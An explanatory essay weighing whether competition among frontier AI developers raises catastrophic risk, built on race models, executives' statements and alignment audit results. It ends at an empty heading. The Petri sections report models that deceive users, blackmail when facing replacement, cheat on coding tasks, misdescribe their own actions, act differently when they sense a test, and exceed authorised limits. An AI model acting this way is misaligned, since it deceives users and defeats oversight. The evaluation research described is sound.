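# Is competition overstated as a source of AI risk? The sceptical case and its critics

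## What is claimed about competition, and four ways to doubt it

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each wants to be first with the next one. The term also covers state projects that do the same work. Many researchers who study the dangers of AI think this rivalry makes all of those dangers worse, and some developers have said so too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in its Charter that it feared late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

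The harms at issue are very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral damage. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system at least as able as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

The argument is that competition leads AI developers to cut safety further than they would without rivals. Arriving first with a stronger system brings customers, scarce engineers and perhaps a lasting lead. Safety work takes time, because developers have to test a system, try to break it and sometimes hold back its release. It also uses computing power. As Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer can use its chips to train stronger models, make models safer or serve customers, but each chip can do only one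 of these at a time. A catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever developer caused it, so a developer that hurries keeps the whole gain from hurrying but bears only part of the danger it adds.

A danger that falls on everyone in this way is a shared hazard. In Gan's model of three competing developers, each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The same problem arises with smaller harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that companies have less reason to spend on safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when it falls on people who never bought the product.

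On the standard account, competition is a risk amplifier, meaning that it causes no catastrophe by itself but makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Grey and Segerie (2025) use this term in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They sort the dangers of AI into misuse by people, misalignment (a system pursues goals its makers did not intend) and systemic harm to institutions, and they describe how racing contributes to each: criminals get powerful tools before defences are ready, developers have less time to find out what a system will do, and businesses build AI into vital services before anyone has worked out how those services fail, much as trading firms adopted fast algorithms before markets had adequate circuit breakers.

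The claim that competition amplifies AI risk is hard to test because nobody can point to a disaster and say that competition alone caused it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that competitive pressure acts mostly through other factors, such as how thoroughly a developer tests and when it releases, and that analysts have to establish those effects in each setting.

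### The race to the bottom in numbers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to hurry. The numbers here are invented. Finishing first is worth 10. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5. If only one hurries, it wins for certain. But each developer that hurries adds a danger that lowers both A's and B's totals by 4.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
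|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 6 |
| A hurries | A gets 6, B gets −4 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by hurrying and 5 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets −3 by hurrying and −4 by being careful. So A hurries whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end at −3 when they could have had 5. Neither has gained on the other, since each still wins half the time. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower a standard because the others might, until all their standards are lower than any of them wanted. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes it as a collective action problem, meaning that each company would prefer a safer outcome that none can reach by acting alone.

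The result in this table depends a good deal on the shared hazard. Hurrying improves a developer's chance of winning by half, which is worth 5, but it also does 4 in harm to each of the two developers. If A had to bear all 8 of that harm, it would lose 3 by hurrying and would stay careful.

Suppose the reward for arriving first is 6 instead of 10. Against a careful rival, A then gets 2 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. Against a hurried rival, it gets −5 by hurrying and −4 by being careful. Care is the better choice in both cases, so the race disappears even though the danger is unchanged. The tipping point is a reward of 8, where half the prize equals the 4 that a developer loses by hurrying. Real developers have more than two speeds, so their behaviour would presumably shift by degrees, but in the same direction.

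The prize also matters less if a lead does not guarantee a win. If the reward stays at 10 but a developer who hurries alone wins three times in four instead of every time, hurrying adds only 2.5 to its expected reward. That is less than the cost of 4, so both developers stay careful. This second quantity, how much a small lead raises the chance of winning, is called decisiveness.

People seem to respond to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and reports that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A two-player game is very different from decision-making at a company, but the result does suggest that a laggard may be a bigger worry than a leader.

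### Firms and states

"The AI race" refers to two contests. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, while states, chiefly the United States and China, compete for economic and military power. Evidence about one contest is not evidence about the other. Writers who think the contest between states has a winner usually mean that somebody could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "complete world domination".

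The most important difference is that companies have a government above them. It can hold them all to a minimum standard, so a careful firm need not fear losing to a careless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to manage beyond a state's borders. A government that fears a foreign rival may also decline to set such a standard for its own companies.

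Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to model a possible race between two states. In the first table, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these numbers matters, and racing is always the better choice. It remains the better choice when they cut the 2 to 1 because a race would raise so many risks at once. They then cut the 4 to 3 because they doubt that a lead would bring lasting domination, and a state no longer gains anything by racing if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it still does better to race too, by 1 to 0, so fear of the rival could start a race that neither side wants. They answer this worry by arguing that no state is certain to race, and that one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. They saw no race to AGI under way between states in 2025, noting that governments were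 investing little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries.

Even "competition between states" may be too broad a description. RAND, an American policy research institute, divides it into five races: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the world market for it, and to manage its large-scale risks. Carelessness would hurt a state in the last race.

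### Total effort and share of effort

"Developers neglect safety" can mean that they do less safety work than before, or that safety is a smaller share of their work. Suppose a developer with a budget of 100 spends 10 on safety. Investors, excited by the race, raise its budget to 1,000, and it now spends 50 on safety. Safety's share of the budget has halved but safety spending has grown fivefold, so each side of the debate can cite a correct figure.

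The total amount of safety work is the right measure if safety means solving a fixed list of problems. But if every gain in capability brings new problems, safety work has to keep pace with capability, and its share is a better measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take roughly the second view. They argue that a racing developer reaches each level of capability sooner, with less safety research behind it than a patient developer would have had.

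The formal models support keeping the two apart. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. But giving each firm more resources can improve safety in a market with few firms, according to a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work. In Gan's model, the share of computing power that each developer puts into capability research can fall as developers join, while the danger from the whole industry rises because more projects can go wrong.

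### Four doubts

One could argue that competition has only a small effect and that, in terms of the table, the prize is nearer 6 than 10. Askell and colleagues allow for this. They note that latecomers can use the front-runner's research and enter a market that others have already explored, and that a race to the bottom is less likely if being first is worth little. They offer their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may rush to deploy when being first pays, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that rivals copy AI advances quickly and that users switch between models based on cost and convenience, so a lead earns less, and for less time, than the word "race" implies.

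A different sceptic thinks that competition makes developers more careful. Customers may prefer the safer product, and courts may punish the careless developer. If the table included a loss of 2 in sales for any developer that hurries, care would be the better choice even with a prize of 10. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the pressure to release better models gave developers strong reasons to build better tools for finding misbehaviour. He cites as evidence an automated auditor called Petri, on whose tests the models of several leading developers improved markedly during 2025. He makes an exception for xAI, Elon Musk's company, and grants that the trend may not survive the next large jump in capability. The scores fit his account, but they would also fit one in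 which researchers got better at their work with or without rivals.

If rivalry is the problem, one possible remedy is centralisation, which means putting the most advanced work into a single project. The table seems to support this, because an owner of both A and B takes the prize at any speed, so haste would lose it 8 and gain it nothing. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) sets out this reasoning and describes a responsible monopolist that gives society time to understand and regulate the technology. Sceptics of the remedy, prominent among them free-market writers, answer that the table leaves out what the monopolist might do with its power. Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls a centralised partnership between government and the big AI companies "the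 ultimate threat", and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) warns that fusing business with government would "embed misalignment by design". Some safety researchers, who share few of these writers' views on regulation, also fear concentrated power.

The last doubt concerns the motives of people who talk about a race. Developers and governments act on the numbers they believe, and they have been told that the prize is 10. Critics of the industry, and some scholars of law and security, suspect that those who say so are serving their own interests. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, says that technology companies use the race with China as a shield against regulation. On the pro-market side, the suspicion falls on talk of danger instead. *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accuses the developer Anthropic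 of seeking rules that would protect its own position. But a statement can serve the speaker and still be true. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show how a firm in a real race could benefit from common rules, because they would ease the pressure to move as fast as its rivals.

A person can hold one of these doubts without holding the others. Arbel and Tokson believe that the contest with China has no finish line and that politicians invoke it to avoid regulating, yet their greatest concern about racing is the damage it does to safety. They expect ordinary commercial rivalry to leave developers time to test, "if only to avoid liability", but think the national race upsets this balance. Rinehart argues that competition has a strong and good effect, so he cannot also hold that it has little effect. A person could accept every step of the standard argument, including the −3 in the corner of the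 table, and still expect a single giant project to be as reckless as two rivals, or to be dangerous in some other way.

The risk from competition can also be overstated and still be serious. Suppose somebody thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10 per cent without competition and 11 per cent with it. They could fairly say that people who talk of competition doubling the risk are overstating it, and still think the extra percentage point is worth a great deal of trouble to remove, because the disaster would be immense. But the larger question for them is where the other 10 per cent comes from. Grey and Segerie list other amplifiers besides racing, including accidents, companies that know of a harm and carry on regardless, and capabilities that arrive sooner than experts expect. A developer with no rivals could still face any of these.

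## The case that competition makes AI more dangerous

In the last section's table, developers were equally able and had two speeds to choose from. The best-known formal model of an AI race lets teams differ in skill and choose any level of caution. It comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016.

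### Skill, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu), and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

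A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Because safety can lower a team's score by at most one point, µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

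Suppose two teams have the same safety level, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If one team cut its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/µ. The value of winning exceeds the value of losing by the team's safety level times its enmity. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the chance that each of those wins ends in disaster would rise by 0.01. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level equals µ divided by twice the enmity. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its own safety level.

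If µ and enmity are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose complete safety. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams do choose complete safety. They also choose it when enmity is 1 if µ is 2 or more, because cutting corners then improves their chances of winning too little to be worth the danger.

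Extra teams make this worse. With five teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ divided by five times the enmity, which is 0.2 in the example, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Cutting corners improves a team's odds of winning by as much as before, but the team expects to win only one time in five, so the danger it adds is less likely to lead to disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then changed what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give at full enmity:

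| | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own skill | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone knows everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge about skill raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak also knows it must gamble to win. When every team's skill is public, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower can overtake it with any safety level below 0.2, and at full enmity the follower prefers even a small chance of building a working AI to letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its own level to 0.3, where the follower could win only by giving up safety altogether. In this version of the model, races are more dangerous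 when they are close.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in these conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

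The model assumes that whoever builds the first powerful AI wins and that carelessness makes a team faster. A sceptic can deny either assumption, or argue that µ is large in the real world. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate µ. They thought that technology mostly determines it, and suggested steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

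### Why a firm might race towards something it expects to be bad

Teams in that model always gain something from the race, because the worst outcome is worth 0 and every other outcome is worth at least as much. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm may prefer that nobody builds AGI. Each firm divides a budget between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. As the number of firms grows, they shift towards speed, which makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they still race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

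Their explanation is that a firm cannot escape the catastrophe by staying out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals will build AGI whatever a firm does, with a 40 per cent chance of a disaster in which the firm would lose 10. If it stays out, it expects to lose 4. If it enters, it has a one in five chance of a prize worth 10, which it can enjoy only if there is no disaster. That chance is worth 1.2, so its expected loss falls to 2.8. The firm does better by entering, although it would prefer that nobody raced and it lost nothing. The example leaves out the danger that the firm's own entry adds. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

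If this is right, an executive can sincerely warn of catastrophe while spending billions on AI, and a high estimate of the danger would not by itself stop the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case in which the catastrophe harms every player equally. That harm cancels out when each player decides how soon to deploy, so in the model a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes similar reasoning between states, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

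The risk of catastrophe is irrelevant to how fast a developer chooses to move only if the developer's speed adds nothing to that risk, or if the developer ignores what it adds. A developer that bears even part of the risk it adds has some reason to slow down, and whether it does depends on how strong that reason is compared with the prize.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure this. He models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three developers in his model chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest.

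In the model, safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later system to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay therefore helps, but it also exposes people for longer to systems that are already dangerous.

In Gan's main scenario, the three racing developers each put half their computing power into research. They complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. He compares this with a common rule that binds all three to a single research share, the one that gives them the highest joint payoff. Under that rule they would put 0.06 per cent of their computing power into research and take 69 months, with a 5.8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Research would nearly stop, and most progress would come from the growth of computing power. Under a rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year,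 the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

Gan explains the gap by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. He measures danger by adding up the monthly risks, on a scale where a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes to 1.39. Under the common rule, developers accept another month if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their rewards a month later. A racing developer counts only its third of the danger, so it needs three times as large a reduction, or 0.0075. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning the prize, and it needs a further reduction of 0.075 to make up for that. In total, it requires a reduction 33 times as large as the one required under the common rule.

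Gan can also switch off either the prize or the shared hazard and see what the developers do:

| What pushes developers to hurry | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize and the shared hazard | 50% | 75% |
| The prize alone | 3.1% | 33% |
| The shared hazard alone | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The prize's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on which of the two causes he removes first. If he removes the prize first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39 per cent. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

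The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if all its gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the average share attributed to the prize falls to 44 per cent and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

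The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of developers, from 53 per cent with two racing developers to 81 per cent with four. Requiring every developer to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety helps less than one might hope, because the racers respond by raising their research share to 75 per cent, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. The chance of catastrophe is then 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent under a common rule with the same amount of safety work. Gan concludes that audits of safety work, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, would not slow the race.

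He finds that development could be slowed without a rule on speed if every developer published its findings about capabilities immediately. All developers would then work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems and add to a shared danger, and each would weigh the whole of that danger against its own share of the gains. In the model, developers then slow to the pace that the common rule would set.

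This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information increased the danger. But the teams in their model only learn how far apart they are, while Gan's developers close the gap by publishing.

Gan names three ways in which publication falls short in practice. A delay before publishing gives the developer a head start, private research gives it a reason to speed up again, and published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* also describes companies now keeping private some research that they might once have shared.

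### How much of Gan's result is assumed

A sceptic can object that Gan assumed, rather than observed, that competition makes developers spend half their computing power on research. He also assumed an 18-month takeoff, then set the decisiveness of the contest so that racing developers would choose that research share. At the value he chose, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. Nobody has measured whether a year's lead raises the odds that much. Gan himself says that the research share he targeted largely determines how much of a racing developer's impatience he attributes to the prize.

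The 75 per cent is also an input, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He took a second figure from the same example, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. He calls his numbers an illustrative scenario, not an estimate.

Gan also reports where the fit breaks down, which happens in four places:

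- **A takeoff shorter than about 13 months.** No level of decisiveness then makes half of computing power the racing choice. This is well within the range that forecasters consider, since the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period run from 9 to 18 months. But the race does not go away. If Gan keeps decisiveness at its original value, developers in a 12-month takeoff put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most that the model allows.
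- **A chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 11.8 per cent.** Developers would then spend half or more on research even if speed did nothing for their odds of the prize.
- **Weak returns to safety research.** Gan assumes that a 12-month pause for safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The fit fails if the pause would leave it above about 49 per cent.
- **Danger that comes mostly from having powerful systems, whatever the speed of building them.** Gan attributes half the danger to this source. If the share is above about 79 per cent, slowing down mainly prolongs the exposure, and the fit fails again.

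The 11.8 per cent limit is the most useful one to a sceptic. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, below the limit. He replies that the model needs the chance given a takeoff at full speed, which should be higher than a general estimate. Someone who believes the lower figure can still accept that developers hurry, but does not need the prize to explain it. At a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, another month of delay lowers the danger total by 0.0031 when developers spend half their computing power on research. That is barely more than the 0.0025 that the common rule requires, so each month of delay under the rule would add little safety.

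Developers in Gan's model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. They care about the prize and the value of their company at the end. Real companies improve their AI partly to increase sales, and a company without rivals might do the same. Some of the speed that Gan attributes to competition could therefore come from wanting to sell more.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of Gan's effect than on its direction. If the contest is half as decisive as he assumes, the chance of catastrophe among racing developers falls from 75 per cent to 49, which is still far above the 5.8 per cent under the common rule. For the sceptic to be right, the prize must hardly depend on speed, the danger must be small, or safety research must gain little from extra time. Reworking the model can't show which of these holds, because that depends on facts about markets and machines.

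### What executives say about their rivals

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have described their own position in much the same terms. They appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and answered "I think so", adding that it would take international collaboration. Amodei said that an enforceable agreement in which both sides slowed down was very hard to reach. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the session, he also says there is a risk of something going wrong "if we're all racing and we go so fast that there's no guardrails".

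Employees of several rival companies have made a similar request. In a statement that Fortune (2026) reported in July, they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" AI development. They were most worried about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

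In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for deliberately slowing improvements in the best models. Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. He thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. He also describes a pressure that the race models omit. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors might punish a company for slowing down even if its rivals did the same.

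This testimony carries some weight, because executives know their own reasons better than outsiders do, and it is striking that competitors agree. But "we would slow down if everyone did" is an easy promise to make while nobody expects everyone to do so. It also shifts responsibility from the company to its rivals and to governments. The September statements may have hurt the companies, since AI shares fell the following week and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale, though delaying a share sale is a much smaller step than slowing research.

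An executive who says "we cannot slow down alone" may mean that it would do no good, or that the company would lose its place at the front. The formal models support the second claim much better than the first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down as well. Gan is less hopeful, but in his main scenario a developer that cuts its research to the common rule's level leads its two rivals to cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The restrained developer would have almost no chance of winning the prize, and the reduction in risk is only 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve, but anyone who believed the 75 per cent figure would consider 18 points a large reduction.

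## The case that competition rewards safer AI

Models of an AI race assume that safety work slows a developer down. Optimists about the market reply that it often also helps the developer compete, because customers don't want to buy an AI model that lies or ignores instructions. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, such as stopping a model from inventing facts or flattering its users. A company that wants millions of users has to do this work anyway, and he suggests calling it "product".

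Rinehart's related argument about tools rests mainly on Petri, an automated auditor. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 for research on alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its makers intended.

### How Petri scores a model

To test a model with Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher first describes a situation in ordinary language. In one example, the model advises a wealth management firm's clients. It finds a file saying that the firm will update it the next day to favour high-risk investments for everyone, because these earn higher fees. The researcher wants to know whether the model will try to protect its existing goals. A second AI model, the auditor, plays a partner at the firm, invents the files and improvises as the conversation develops. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36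 scales, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation, including a catch-all scale for anything worrying called "misaligned behavior".

The first trial covered 14 models and 111 situations. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, so each model under test received 2,775 marks on every scale. On the catch-all scale, which runs from 0 to 1 with lower scores better, Anthropic reported averages of about 0.15 for its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-5. The worst scores, between 0.42 and 0.44, went to two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, OpenAI's older GPT-4o and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. These scores are useful only for comparing models, because they depend on how many of the situations tempt a model to misbehave. A score of 0.15 does not mean that a model misbehaved 15 per cent of the time.

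In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes the trend that Rinehart relies on. In early 2025, developers were using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and several of the resulting models lied or cheated on programming tasks. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. But Anthropic's September Claude models scored much better than those from May, and the November model scored better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well, and Google's models also improved.

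Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which used 181 situations, confirmed that newer models did better than their predecessors on most scales. The exception was xAI, whose Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned.

This exception counts against Rinehart's argument. xAI sells to the same customers as the other developers, so competition was evidently not enough to make all of them careful. Petri's history is also less commercial than Rinehart implies. Anthropic built it on a testing framework from a British government body, gave it away to everyone, including rivals, and later handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs. A company that saw its auditor mainly as an advantage over rivals would have kept it. Anthropic may still gain from a popular test on which its own models do well, but that is a weaker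 claim than Rinehart's.

### Models that notice the test

The scores fell, but the models may have learned to recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic wrote in *Petri 2.0* that this "risks overestimating safety". Its researchers tried to make the situations more realistic by rewriting them and adding a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced a suspicion that they were being tested by a median of 47 per cent. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. If they had behaved well only because they spotted the test, misbehaviour should have risen. But the researchers could count only the suspicions that models voiced, and about half of those remained.

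Leike also cites the development of Claude Opus 4.5, when Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made the model prone to suspect it was being tested. The final model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. He concludes that test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement, but adds that he cannot speak for other companies' models. Rinehart's claim also covers Google and OpenAI, for which this check is missing.

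Later research from Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code from working systems. A judge model then compared audits with genuine transcripts and found the audit more realistic in 32.8 per cent of comparisons, up from 4.6 per cent. The models under test cheated at about the same rate as before, which is reassuring, but the judge had rarely found the original audits as realistic as real use.

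A low score also covers only the situations that testers thought of. In earlier experiments, models from several developers had used blackmail when they faced replacement. Anthropic wrote training material aimed at this kind of behaviour, and Leike says the rate has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers used Petri in 2026 to explore a wider range of simulated workplaces, they found new kinds of harmful behaviour.

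AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built a more realistic simulation on top of Petri, in which the model works as a programmer inside an AI company. Ahlqvist and colleagues, in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, run the model inside the software that surrounds it in normal use. The need for such work suggests the 2025 trend is fairly good evidence that Claude models misbehave less in familiar situations, weaker evidence about other developers' models, and little evidence about a future model that could hide its suspicion of being tested.

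### Safety by trial and correction

Rinehart interprets the trend using the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's theory of risk. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argued that nobody knows in advance what will make people safe. A precaution may help or do harm, and people often learn which only afterwards. He contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harm before it happens, with resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. He favoured resilience because people learn something from every correction that makes the next one easier. On this view, a developer that stops because the next step might be dangerous also gives up what it would have learned about managing the danger.

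The events of 2025 fit this account well. Developers released models that lied, found out why, and released better ones within months.

But people can correct a failure only if they survive it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure, and developers release 100 of them. The chance of at least one failure is then 63 per cent. That risk is tolerable for the sake of what developers learn if a failure means a scandal and a recall, but if it means a catastrophe on the scale that worries safety researchers, the knowledge comes too late.

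Some alignment researchers think that AI is in the first situation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he thought current methods would suffice, as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He reasons that models improve too smoothly and cost too much to build for any one of them to give its owner, or itself, an overwhelming advantage. His argument depends on low decisiveness, so someone who thinks a short lead could settle the contest cannot use it.

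Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models produce. Once a model's actions are beyond human understanding, researchers would have to correct errors they could not see. Rinehart accepts part of this, and calls it an open question whether the cycle of correction can keep up with gains in capability. Competition both helps and hinders that cycle, since it brings more trials but leaves less time to learn from each one.

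Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster. They notice when a model invents a legal case, but not when a developer cuts the chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in a million. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made much the same point more strongly in Transformer. He thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies will not build it without regulation because they would need to make their systems millions of times safer.

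### The race to the top

Anthropic responds that a company can change what its rivals do. It calls this a race to the top, in which rivals raise a standard because customers, staff or regulators reward whoever leads on it. Amodei argues that a developer has to stay competitive, and sometimes lead, while showing that it can also be safe. He says engineers will then prefer to work there, customers and regulators will come to expect the same from everyone, and other companies will follow for their own benefit.

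The usual example of competition rewarding safety is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published one and other developers followed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Kevin Frazier interviewed for the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025), has pointed out that Meta took 17 months longer than Anthropic to publish its framework. That is a long time in an industry where Anthropic alone released new models in May, September and November of 2025. Adler thinks this race to the top is worth having but needs laws to raise the minimum safety standard.

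Critics also expect rivals to copy the form of a policy more readily than its substance. Publishing a document takes little effort and outsiders can read it, but they cannot easily see how thoroughly a company tests its models or whether it would hold one back.

Anthropic, the company that popularised the race to the top, rewrote its safety framework in 2026 and weakened its promise to delay dangerous models. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which summarises reporting by Axios, describes this as a choice to race rivals instead of delaying risky AI. On that one promise, Anthropic lowered its standard because others might not match it, as companies do in a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

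The signs are better in China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model, with independent assessments of the most severe risks, a first for a major Chinese developer. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of another. These steps cost money or make a product less capable, so they are more than a formality. But they start from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers provided safety reports for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31.

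Whether competition caused the change is less clear. Thorbecke also credits the debate abroad and Beijing's plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, because the threat of lawsuits or regulation can lead a company to the same decision as the fear of losing customers.

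### What safety costs

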